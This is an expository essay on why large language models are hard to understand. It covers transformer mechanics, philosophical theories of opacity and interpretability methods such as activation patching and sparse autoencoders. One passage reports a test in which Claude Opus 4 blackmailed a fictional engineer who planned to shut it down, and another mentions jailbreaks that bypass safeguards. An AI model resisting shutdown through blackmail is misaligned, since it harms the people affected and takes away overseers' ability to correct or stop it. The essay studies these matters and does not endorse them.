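# Epistemic problems in studying large language models

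## What is known about a trained language model, and what is not

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Anyone with a complete copy of a model can read every number in it, but nobody can fully explain how it arrives at its answers, so even its makers study it by experiment, much as biologists study an organism.

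The study of large language models is young. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current models, dates from 2017. OpenAI's GPT-3, which could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, followed in 2020, and mass use began with ChatGPT at the end of 2022. In September 2026, several generations of models later and the day after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI companies still do not know exactly how their models think, or what the models can do when they work on their own with other AI agents.

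### One sentence, from text to probabilities

Given the unfinished sentence "The cat is on the", an example from Millière and Buckner's *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the program first cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. GPT-4's tokenizer splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". GPT-3's keeps "940" whole but splits "941" in two, which largely explains why such models can struggle with arithmetic on long numbers. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to Barolo's *From Tokens to Agents* (2026).

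The program then turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and adds information about the token's position in the sentence. Every later step is arithmetic on these vectors. The vectors pass through a stack of blocks, 12 in a small model and more than 100 in some large ones. Each block contains an attention layer and a feed-forward layer.

The attention layer moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes three new vectors, called the query, the key and the value. To calculate how much token A draws on token B, it multiplies A's query by B's key, entry by entry, and adds up the results. The layer then averages the value vectors, giving more weight to tokens with higher sums, and adds the result to A's vector. In models that generate text, a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. Through attention, "bank" ends up with very different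 vectors in "I went to the river bank" and "I deposited money at the bank", although it starts with the same vector in both.

The feed-forward layer, also called a multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each token's vector separately. It expands the vector into a longer list, applies a simple non-linear function to each entry, and shrinks the result back to the original size. The entries of the longer list are the model's neurons. According to Barolo, these layers hold about two thirds of the numbers learned in training.

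After the last block the model turns the final vector into one score z for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

"Mat" will probably get a high value here. The program uses a sampling rule to pick one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next one. The rule usually involves chance, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

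A language model's weights, or parameters, are the multipliers that turn one vector into the next, and they are the same for every input. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input.

### Where the weights come from

Nobody chooses the weights; they begin as random numbers, so the model's first predictions are no better than chance. The training program feeds the model a stretch of text and compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next. The usual measure of error, called the loss, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If "mat" was correct and got a probability of 0.08, the loss is about 2.5; at 0.5 it would be about 0.7. The gradient descent algorithm then works out which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, and shifts the weight slightly that way. Millière and Buckner describe training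 as repeating this over billions of steps. The largest version of Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, has 70 billion weights and trained on 2 trillion tokens.

A model at this stage continues text fluently, whether or not the result is true or useful, so developers train it further, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rank the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and developers use its scores to adjust the first model's weights. After that the weights stay fixed, and a conversation with the chatbot changes only its activations.

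Nobody building a language model writes a procedure for finding a rhyme or naming a capital city. *Why does gradient descent matter?* points out that engineers write ordinary, readable code, but that this code only adjusts the model's numbers. The page accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book against building superintelligent AI, though the point doesn't depend on the book's conclusion. This distinction also helps explain a recurring quarrel. When some engineers hear that nobody understands what goes on inside an AI, they think it means that nobody understands training, and they are naturally indignant.

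In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US President, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the opacity of AI models. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false. John Carmack, a programmer who signed the statement, later called it "clearly incorrect", according to the book's companion page *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*.

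### What can be read off, and what cannot

A person with full access to a model knows its architecture, training code, training data and weights exactly, and can compute every activation for any input. Few people have this access. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the weights of their leading models, and they choose what to disclose about the training data. Outsiders who study these models therefore work mostly from input and output text. Open-weight models such as Llama 3 and DeepSeek R1 come with the weights but not the training data. A few projects, including OLMo 2 from the research institute AI2, also publish the data, code and training logs.

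Full access to a model still leaves three large gaps in what researchers know. The first is the procedure that the weights carry out. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares the available data to a perfect map of a person's brain with an electrode on every neuron, and observes that all these numbers "don't add up to an explanation". In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott argues that researchers can say in general what an attention layer does, and can state the exact arithmetic for one input, but cannot say which behaviour a given component serves without further experiments. By contrast, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that the builders of the chess computer Deep Blue could have explained what each number in the program meant and roughly what would happen if they changed it.

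The second gap concerns untried inputs. Anyone with the weights can find out how a model responds to a new prompt by running it, but they lack a description of the model that would let them work out the response without running it. Testing every input is infeasible because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 possible inputs of just 20 tokens.

The third gap is why training produced this model and not some other. No one explicitly trained language models to judge grammar or to keep track of what a character in a story knows, but their predictions respond to both. Trott notes that researchers have hypotheses about which abilities training should bring, but nothing like the mechanical understanding that people have of a toaster oven. The gap may be narrowing. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that such a theory has begun to emerge, though it lists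 ten open directions, from predicting scaling laws to eliminating the settings that engineers now tune by hand. Scaling laws describe how a model's average error falls with more data, computing power and weights, but that average doesn't show which abilities the model will have or how it will produce them.

Philosophers call a process epistemically opaque to someone who does not know all the steps that matter for justifying its result. Some argue that language models are opaque in a new way, while others claim they are simply the most complex artefacts yet.

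### "Grown, not built"

Researchers often summarize this in a slogan. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that AI systems are "grown more than they are built", a saying he credits to his co-founder Chris Olah. Developers set the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, as a gardener supplies water, sunlight and a trellis, but they don't design the internal mechanisms that form during training. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a chapter called "Grown, Not Crafted".

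The slogan helps explain how people can create something they don't understand, but it doesn't make clear what they don't understand, which is Trott's main complaint. His less catchy but better alternative is that engineers know what they train a model to do and how they train it, but don't always know why it ends up doing other things, or how it does them.

The comparison with plants misleads in other ways too. Researchers can read every value inside a model, copy the model exactly, or change one value and rerun it, none of which a gardener can do with a tomato plant. The slogan also understates how deliberately people use feedback to shape a model's conduct. It can also suggest that models are unique among human products, but one contributor to the discussion of *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* groups them with plant cultivars and most pharmaceutical drugs. Questions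 about why these things behave as they do lack straightforward answers, unlike the same questions about bridges, planes and the Linux kernel. People have long used drugs on good evidence without knowing how they work, which suggests asking what knowledge a given claim about a model requires.

### Five kinds of claim

Statements about a language model can describe at least five things: what it did, what it can do, what it tends to do, how it does these things, and what it will never do. Evidence that amply supports one kind of statement can give almost no support to another.

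Claims about what a model did are the easiest to support. For example, in a demonstration by the research lab Transluce, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Establishing this requires a record of the exact model, the full input, the sampling settings and the output. Even that record can be hard to get for a commercial product. ChatGPT, as Barolo notes, is an application built around a model, with its own hidden instructions, safety filters and tools, so a user who saves a strange reply may not know which part produced it.

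A model that wrongly says 9.11 is larger than 9.9 may still be able to compare decimals. Transluce's researchers found that some of the strongest activations had to do with dates and Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. When they suppressed those activations, the model gave the right answer. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence (having a capability) from performance (showing it). A right answer can also mislead, because the model may have seen the test question in its training data and be repeating the answer. A claim about what a model can do therefore needs a definition of the capability, new questions of varied difficulty, and several ways of asking them. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) argues for starting from the definition, since results shift with the context, small changes to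 the input and the strategy for generating answers.

What a model tends to do is a separate matter, and more of a tendency is not always better. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the example of a system that prefers red things to blue and has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight preference for red is enough to spoil the choice. If the blue pot holds $200, a much stronger preference does no harm. The standard model of a capability makes the chance of success rise steadily with ability θ:

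P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here b is the difficulty of the question, a says how sharply success depends on ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. For a tendency the paper multiplies two such curves, so that success is likely only while θ lies between a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u:

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ))

The factor A scales the peak to 1. The researchers pushed six families of models towards one end or the other of several tendencies, including risk aversion, and estimated θ from the models' answers. Estimates from one set of questions predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and tendencies and capabilities together predicted it better than either alone. These results are encouraging, but the researchers had induced the tendencies themselves, and another language model, GPT-4.1, had set the limits for each question. Evidence for a tendency that nobody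 has induced has to come from many repeated trials in situations like those in which people will use the model. The trials also have to be easy enough that a lack of ability isn't mistaken for a preference.

Claims about how a model does something need evidence from inside the model. A model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas may answer "Austin". Amodei reports that Anthropic's researchers traced an intermediate step, in which a pattern of activations for "Dallas" triggers one for "Texas", which combines with "capital" to give "Austin". Researchers call such a pattern a feature, and a connected set of parts that carries out one computation a circuit. But a model that had memorised a link between the question and the answer would give the same answer. Telling these apart requires an intervention, which means changing an internal value and observing the output. If replacing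 the "Texas" pattern with one for "California" changed the answer to "Sacramento", that would strongly support the two-step account. Interventions also have pitfalls. Quanta Magazine describes some models in which several groups of components do the same job, and others in which switching one part off causes other parts to take over its function.

Saying that a language model "only predicts the next word" describes its training objective but doesn't explain how it works. Millière and Buckner use the term "Redescription Fallacy" for concluding from such a description that a model lacks some mental capacity. They compare this to arguing that a piano can't produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings.

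Claims that a model will never do something are the hardest to prove. Suppose a company says that its model will never give a user instructions for making a nerve agent. No number of successful tests can prove this, though a single failure would refute it. If 3,000 randomly chosen requests produce no failure, the 95% confidence upper bound on the failure rate for similar requests is still about 1 in 1,000. And people who want the instructions don't choose their requests at random. Amodei concedes that jailbreaks, prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, can only be found empirically. Proving the company's claim would require an argument that covers every possible input, and that would take either an understanding of the mechanism that nobody yet has or a barrier outside the model that holds whatever the model does.

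## The view that language models are opaque in a new way

Dario Amodei also claims that this lack of understanding is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Assessing this claim requires specifying what kind of understanding is missing and which older technologies to compare. Philosophers of science already had terms for this from years of debate over whether computer simulations are opaque and whether anything about their opacity was new.

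### What makes a process opaque

The usual definition comes from Paul Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at time t if X does not know, at t, all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all. If R is the set of relevant elements and K(X, t) is everything X knows at t, then:

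opaque to X at t: R ⊄ K(X, t)

essentially opaque to X: given X's nature, R ⊆ K(X, t) is impossible at any t

Under this definition, a process is opaque only relative to a particular person at a particular time. It can be opaque to its users but clear to its engineers, or opaque now but clear in ten years. Whether it is opaque also depends on what counts as "relevant". Humphreys notes that one mathematician may treat a step as part of what justifies a theorem, while another finds it too trivial to mention.

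Humphreys thought that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans, because the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce. He dated this to the 1940s, when scientists first used electronic computers to derive results from theories. He was replying to Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who had argued that simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems, so the debate over novelty predates large language models.

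Language models easily meet the basic definition of opacity. A model with 70 billion weights performs roughly 140 billion additions and multiplications per token, which would take a person working at one per second about 4,400 years. But nobody could work through a modern weather forecast by hand either, so language models aren't special in this respect.

It's less clear that language models are essentially opaque. Humphreys says that if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that now require simulation, the opacity would disappear. Similarly, if someone found a short and accurate account of how a model names state capitals, most of those 140 billion operations would stop being relevant to that answer, and nobody has proved that there is no such account.

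Kathleen Creel objected in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) that speed is irrelevant. Even a simple calculation runs too fast to watch, but a programmer can read the logs afterwards. A program can still be opaque because following every step of one run doesn't show what it would do with another input, or how much each step contributed to the result.

Creel instead divides transparency into three forms. Functional transparency means knowing which algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries it out, and run transparency means knowing what happened in a particular run, on particular hardware and data. Someone can have any of these without the others. Climate modellers, for example, obscure which algorithm a program carries out when they add "kludges", patches that make it work but have no basis in theory. Cosmic rays can flip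 bits in a balloon-borne telescope's computer, which nobody could discover by reading the code.

Language models are much more transparent in some of these forms than in others. Creel points out that machine learning involves two algorithms, the one that does the training and the one that training produces. Engineers know the training algorithm, but they lack functional transparency for the learned one. As for structural transparency, programmers understand all of the code that runs a basic language model, which is only a few hundred lines long. This helps less than it would with ordinary software, because most of the code just multiplies by the weights. Creel says that for neural networks in general, a map of the parts isn't enough when the parts are so small, simple and numerous.

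Run transparency depends on how much access a person has to the model. A researcher with the weights can log every activation, while someone using a commercial chatbot can't even see the full input. Creel also includes knowledge of the data in run transparency. Her example is software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. If police arrest one racial group more often for the same crimes, the arrest records will be biased, and reading the code won't reveal this. Outsiders can't check a language model's training data for this kind of bias if the company keeps the data secret.

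Florian Boge, another philosopher of science, drew a distinction in 2022 that comes closer to what might be new about this opacity. How-opacity is ignorance of how a network changes in response to its training data. What-opacity is ignorance of what the network learned from the data that makes it succeed. Researchers can reduce one without reducing the other. For example, physicists training networks to detect a new particle have removed the information about one quantity at a time, such as the particle's mass, and measured how far accuracy fell. This shows which quantities the network relied on, but not how training led it to rely on them.

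Simulations are opaque because of their complexity, but they don't have what-opacity in Boge's sense, since their programmers begin with an account of the thing they want to simulate. Language models are opaque in both ways. Researchers investigating why Llama said that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9 had to discover that dates and Bible verses were involved, because nobody had deliberately built that connection into the model.

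### Are they the most complex artefacts yet?

According to Facchini and Termine, most researchers who try to make AI explainable implicitly treat opacity as a by-product of a system's inner complexity. If they are right, language models might be opaque in a new way simply because they are more complex than anything people built before. But different ways of measuring complexity give conflicting results. The figures in the table are rounded.

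| Artefact | Number of parts | Length of a short description | Separable parts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's Blackwell chip (2024) | 208 billion transistors | Far shorter than the full layout | Yes, by design |
| The internet | Billions of devices, many with billions of transistors each | Longer than for the other three | Largely, by design |
| The Linux kernel | Tens of millions of lines of code | About 0.15 gigabytes, compressed | Partly |
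| Llama 2, largest version | 70 billion weights | At most 140 gigabytes | By layer; by function, mostly unknown |

The internet has by far the most parts, since it includes the machines that store and run the language models. The chip has about three times as many transistors as Llama 2 has weights, although some newer models have more weights than the chip has transistors. It's also unclear whether weights and transistors are comparable units. Each weight is typically a 16-bit number, and ordinary computer memory uses one transistor per bit, so storing Llama 2 takes over a trillion transistors.

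A large number of parts doesn't make something hard to understand. A glass of water has far more molecules than a model has weights, yet people understand water well enough without tracking each molecule. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who said that tracking every molecule would produce a mountain of computer tape in which nobody could recognise the water's temperature or turbulence.

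Computer scientists often measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces a thing. There are two obvious ways to produce a model's weights W: copy them out, or rerun the training. So the shortest program, K(W), can't be much longer than the shorter of these:

K(W) ≤ min(|W|, |training code| + |data| + |random seed|) + c

The vertical bars mean length, and c is a small constant for the instructions that unpack the rest. For Llama 2, the training recipe is longer than the weights, even though the code is compact, because the recipe includes the training text. At two bytes each, the weights take up 140 gigabytes. The 2 trillion training tokens come from a vocabulary of 32,000, so each needs 15 bits, for a total of 3,750 gigabytes. Even compressed eightfold, the text would be over three times as long as the weights. If one takes the text as given, because it exists anyway,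 the code and the seed add very little.

By this measure, Llama 2 takes roughly a thousand times as much space to copy out as the Linux kernel. But length isn't the same as opacity either. A telephone directory is easy to understand, even though it has no very short description, and a program of a few lines can behave in ways its author can only discover by running it.

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) offers a more useful measure. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than the interactions between them. His example is a well-insulated building whose rooms contain cubicles with thin partitions. Within hours the cubicles in a room reach about the same temperature, while the differences between rooms last for days. Someone studying one room over a few hours can ignore the others, and someone studying the whole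 building over a week needs only each room's average temperature. Simon warned that we may be largely unable to understand complex systems without this structure, because we would have to track too many interactions at once.

This measure matters most for knowledge because it determines whether anyone can study one part without studying the whole. Chip designers divide a chip into blocks with limited connections between them, and they document the divisions. Software is less cleanly divided. Konrad Hinsen argues that the architecture Simon described is uncommon in software and that today's development tools don't seem to support it.

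A language model is clearly divided into layers, but these may not correspond to separate functions. Every layer can read and add to a shared vector for each token, so a single layer can contribute to thousands of tasks, each of which can involve many layers. Researchers have found some circuits that each seem to do a single job, but nobody knows how much of a model can be divided this way. Other artefacts have more parts and longer descriptions, but language models might be the hardest to divide into parts with separate functions. Nobody has measured this well enough to say.

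### What might really be new

The best argument that language models are opaque in a new way is that nobody has a blueprint of what a trained model does, nobody had a theory of its parts before training produced them, and people can ask it almost anything. This argument doesn't depend on the model's size.

When a chip malfunctions, an engineer can compare it with its design and find where they differ. When a language model gives a false answer, there is no such design to compare it with. The program may be multiplying exactly the right numbers, and the answer is an error only in the sense that people didn't want it. Chip designers also know what a transistor does before they place it, and a manufacturer can test one on its own, but no specification describes what an individual neuron in a language model does.

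The range of inputs limits how much testing can make up for the missing blueprint and theory. The philosopher Eric Schliesser's *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026) drew a reply from a reader in operations research who explains mathematical models to decision makers. The reader says that with an optimisation model, an expert can trace how the inputs led to the output and explain the rules. With a conventional machine learning model, the expert has to rely on statistics, but the developers at least trained it to answer a specific question and measured how well it did so. Developers instead train language models to predict text and tune them on measures they don't fully disclose, and people then ask the models to solve unrelated problems.

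None of these features is unique to language models. Creel discusses genetic programming, in which a computer mutates and recombines programs and keeps the ones that do best. The final program can be one that nobody wrote and few people can follow. A general-purpose computer will accept any program. Farmers bred crops for thousands of years without a theory of genes. But it's hard to think of an earlier technology that had all three features and that people relied on for such varied work.

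Other people do have all three. Another reader, Kenny Easwaran, suggested that relying on a language model is a lot like relying on a human expert. On this view, earlier computers made work more transparent, and language models are undoing some of that. Schliesser agrees that the two are alike. He thinks language models intensify an old problem of government rather than create a new one, since rulers have always depended on officials whose work they couldn't follow, and states developed audits and courts partly to cope with this.

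The resemblance is real, but the methods for dealing with human opacity don't work very well on language models. A third reader pointed out that a ruler can send an auditor to ask officials what they did. Someone can also ask a chatbot what it did, but its explanation is more generated text and may not describe the computation that produced its answer. People also have a lifetime of experience with other people's mistakes, but only a few years of experience with language models.

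### Does the opacity matter?

Researchers can have much better access to language models than to human brains. Neuroscientists record from a small fraction of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons and can't return a brain to an earlier state. Researchers with a model's weights can record all of its activations and restore an earlier state as often as they like. The claim that language models are the most opaque things people have ever studied is therefore wrong, at least about access. But nearly complete access can still leave a lot unexplained. Biologists published the wiring of a small worm's 302 neurons in 1986 and still can't explain everything the worm does.

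Eryk Salvaggio (2025), in *The Black Box Myth*, suspects that talk of opacity is partly marketing. In one of his examples, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 by having it act as an assistant at a fictional company. The prompt included emails about an engineer who planned to shut the model down and seemed to be having an affair. 84% of the model's responses involved blackmail, and reporters linked this to the claim that advanced models are black boxes. Salvaggio thinks there was no great mystery, because the prompt set up a story and the model continued it. He argues that AI companies benefit from this kind of awe, since without it a product its makers can't control would just look shoddy.

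His strongest point is that transparency differs from interpretability. A company needs no scientific breakthrough to publish its system prompt (the hidden instructions that come before the user's message), its training data and the criteria it used to select them. In Creel's terms, this is run transparency that companies choose to withhold, and it is convenient for them to call the result a "black box".

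But Salvaggio concedes that the models' inner workings are opaque, and some of his reassurances are too hasty. He says that whatever appears most often in the training data appears most often in the output, yet developers use human feedback to move a model away from the most common continuation. Commercial interests can also favor denying opacity. Andreessen Horowitz, an investor hoping to discourage regulation, told lawmakers in 2023 that AI's opacity had been "resolved". A company's motives are a good reason to check its claims, but they don't determine whether those claims are true.

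Emily Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, accepts that neural networks are opaque but denies that this is the main obstacle to learning from them. She starts with a model of segregation by the economist Thomas Schelling. Two kinds of coin are placed on a checkerboard, and a coin is moved if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. The board ends up segregated. Researchers can learn from this how mild preferences could produce segregation, without knowing how a programmer implemented the rule. But to explain why real cities are segregated, they need evidence that people choose where to live in this way. Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence link uncertainty.

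She then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One identifies skin cancer from photographs, and doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the network can add to their understanding. Another, Deep Patient, predicts 78 medical conditions from hospital records, but seems partly to pick up on whether a doctor had ordered a test. The third tries to identify gay people from their faces. Given five photographs each of a gay man and a straight man, it identified the gay man 91% of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones in the womb, although some of the features it used were grooming habits and dating-profile conventions. Sullivan concludes that how much people can learn from these networks depends on the evidence connecting each one to what it predicts, since their opacity is about the same.

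Boge replied that this does not go far enough, because evidence for a link has to connect the world with something the network has learned, and what-opacity means that researchers may not know what that is. Doctors could interpret the skin cancer network because they already had the right concepts. If a network found a pattern that no existing concept fits, researchers would be unsure what evidence to look for.

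Sullivan's conclusion doesn't carry over when the language model is itself the thing to explain. She says that her argument is about using models to understand something else, and that black boxes can get in the way of understanding how a model works. Someone who wants to know why a model gave a dangerous answer is asking how the model works.

Her notion of a link is still useful there. A researcher's diagram of how a language model names capital cities is also a model, with the network as its target, and someone has to show that the diagram matches the network.

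Her conclusion applies to some research on human language. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, consider theories that children can't learn grammar without certain innate constraints. If a language model learns the same grammar without those constraints, that counts against such a theory, however the model works internally. Using a model to explain how people process language is harder. Suzuki and Sugawara require the model's internal workings to correspond to the brain's at some suitable level, and opacity is an obstacle to showing this.

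Duede (2022) defends the scientific use of opaque systems on different grounds. How scientists come up with an idea is separate from how they justify it. If a neural network suggests a new material, chemists can make the material and measure it, and their measurements justify their claims about it even if nobody knows why the network suggested it. This seems right wherever there is an independent test, but people often ask chatbots questions because they don't have one.

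History gives some reason to worry less about not knowing how something works. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot laid the foundations of thermodynamics in 1824. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane didn't explain how it reduces pain and inflammation until 1971. People have relied on things they couldn't explain before, so Amodei's claim is too strong if it means only that such reliance is unprecedented.

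But these technologies had narrow uses. An early steam engine pumped water, and its owner could see whether the water level was falling. A drug trial tests a particular dose on a particular kind of patient, and its results can mislead people who apply them to other doses or patients. Doctors in the late 1950s prescribed thalidomide to pregnant women as a seemingly safe sedative, and it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. People use language models for so many things that they are constantly going beyond what anyone has tested.

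How much this matters depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Sullivan (2022) argues in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that higher risks call for more evidence from outside the model and more transparency about its inferences. A good record is probably enough for a chatbot that suggests recipes, but it isn't enough for one that helps run a power station, where dangerous inputs may be so rare that the record doesn't include any.

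Schliesser also worries that failures involving language models may be hard to investigate. Engineers learn a lot from disasters by working backwards to their causes. Crash investigators, for example, read the flight recorder and sometimes reassemble the wreckage. If a language model contributed to a disaster, he says, investigators might establish that its output was to blame without finding out which instructions or internal states caused that output. He adds that language models have no equivalent of the flight recorder.

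The recording problem looks easier to solve than he suggests. If a company kept the weights, the full input and the sampling settings, investigators could rerun the model and log every activation, which is much more than anyone can recover from a crashed plane. They would still have to work out what the activations meant.

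## The view that their mechanisms can be recovered by taking them apart

Mechanistic interpretability is research that aims to work out what a network's activations mean and to explain the network's behaviour by its internal parts and their causal relations. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes it as reverse-engineering a model's computations. Practitioners agree that nobody designed the mechanisms inside a language model, but they think that training produced them and that researchers can recover them. On this view, some of a network's parts form circuits, and anyone with the weights can check what a circuit does by changing it and observing the output.

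This view could turn out to be false. Training only pushes a model towards better predictions, and it might produce a network in which no part has a function that a person could describe. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) say that mechanistic interpretability rests on the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise, meaning when they do well on inputs outside their training data. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and argue that the project is intractable without it.

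### What counts as a mechanism

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, connect the field to an older idea in the philosophy of science, that a mechanism is a set of things and activities organised so that together they produce some phenomenon. "Aspirin relieves pain" only states a regularity. The mechanistic explanation is that aspirin blocks an enzyme the body uses to make prostaglandins, which make nerves more sensitive to pain. An explanation like this also suggests where to intervene, since a chemist can look for other drugs that block the same enzyme.

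There has to be some way of telling which parts belong to a mechanism. The philosopher Carl Craver proposed one, mutual manipulability, in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). Let S be a whole system and X one of its parts. X is a component of the mechanism for something S does if both of these hold:

change what X does → what S does changes

change what S does → what X does changes

The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, meets both conditions for being part of the mechanism of memory. Damage to it leaves people unable to form new memories, and its activity changes when people memorise things. Stopping someone's heart also stops them remembering, but learning a list of words barely affects the heartbeat, so the heart isn't part of the mechanism.

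For a language model, changing X means overwriting activations, and changing S usually means giving the model a different prompt. Critics of Craver, notably Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter, object that nobody can change what a whole does without changing some of its parts, so changing S isn't really a separate intervention. The objection has some force here because a new prompt alters a huge number of activations at once, many of which may have nothing to do with the behaviour in question.

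Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability by the explanations it seeks, which must be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A model-level explanation covers only the network itself, not the sampling rule, tools and hidden instructions of a product like ChatGPT. An ontic explanation refers only to things that are really in the network, which excludes convenient fictions, even those that predict well. "Causal-mechanistic" means the explanation runs step by step from input to output without gaps, and "falsifiable" means some possible result would refute it. This definition excludes testing a chatbot on exam questions and finding a neuron whose activity merely correlates with French text.

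For Ayonrinde and Jaburi, an explanation must also do more than predict the right outputs. It is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations, layer by layer. Schoolchildren, for example, add 36 and 59 by adding the units, carrying the one and adding the tens. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku instead uses separate circuits for the last digit and for the size of the total. An explanation based on carrying would predict the model's correct answers but be wrong about how it reaches them.

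Supporters of the approach disagree about whether there is one correct way to divide up a model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think each network has a single ideal explanation, although they accept that the most helpful version depends on a person's concepts and purposes. Williams and colleagues doubt that any single division is correct, and they criticise the ambition they find in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) of "carving neural networks at their joints". In biology, a neuron's firing can be a simple step in one mechanism and the product of another, in which ion channels open and close. Neither level is more real. Williams and colleagues would judge a division by how well it helps people understand, predict and intervene.

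### Activation patching

Activation patching is a way of finding where in a model the information behind an answer sits. Researchers choose two prompts that differ in one respect and should get different answers, such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and the same sentence with "Oakland". They also choose an output score, often the difference between the model's scores for the two answers:

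score = z(Austin) − z(Sacramento)

Because of how softmax works, this is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. The procedure takes three runs, here with invented numbers:

1. Run the clean prompt, with "Dallas", and save every activation. The score is 3.0, so "Austin" is about 20 times as likely as "Sacramento".
2. Run the altered prompt, with "Oakland". The score is −1.0, so "Sacramento" is about 2.7 times as likely as "Austin".
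3. Run the altered prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its saved value from the clean run, and let the model compute everything after it as usual. The score is now 2.0.

share recovered = (patched − altered) / (clean − altered) = (2.0 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 75%

Restoring that one activation recovers three quarters of the difference between the prompts. Researchers repeat the last run for each layer and token to map where the information is.

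The percentages aren't shares of a total, so they can add up to far more than 100%. Restoring the vector for "Dallas" before the first block recovers everything, because it turns the altered prompt back into the clean one. Restoring the last token's vector after the last block also recovers everything. The results between these two points are more useful. If restoring the "Dallas" vector works up to layer 15, and restoring the last token's vector works only from layer 16, attention probably moved the information from one to the other at about that depth.

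Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction by putting an activation from the Oakland run into the Dallas run and measuring how far the score falls. The two directions can give different results if, for example, two circuits can each produce "Austin" without the other. Restoring either one repairs the answer, but damaging only one doesn't change it because the other still works.

The results also depend on the choice of prompts. Both of these prompts ask for a capital, so activations that represent only "capital" are much the same in both runs. Restoring them changes almost nothing, even if the model couldn't answer without them. To find them, researchers would need prompts that ask for different things, such as one for the capital and one for the largest city.

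Patching also locates information without identifying it. A vector that recovers 75% of the difference could represent Dallas, Texas or the word "Austin".

### Sparse autoencoders

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to things that look unrelated, which makes it hard to describe what a vector represents neuron by neuron. One hypothesis, superposition, is that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting unrelated features share neurons. Researchers train a second, much simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

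Given a vector x from the language model, the autoencoder computes:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The entries of f measure how active each feature is, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, so x̂ is a weighted sum of directions that should come close to x. The vector x might have 4,000 entries and f might have 100,000. In the basic version, training minimises this loss over a very large collection of activations, which researchers gather by running the language model on ordinary text:

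L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

The squared term measures how badly x̂ copies x. The sum penalises active features, and the constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could copy x perfectly by using thousands of features at once, and researchers would learn little from the result. They also keep each column of W_dec at length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking f and lengthening the columns.

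The penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate features a little. Suppose only one feature is active, its true strength is 5 and λ is 2. If the autoencoder estimates the strength as f, the loss is (5 − f)² + 2f, which is smallest at f = 4, a fifth too low. Some later designs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features.

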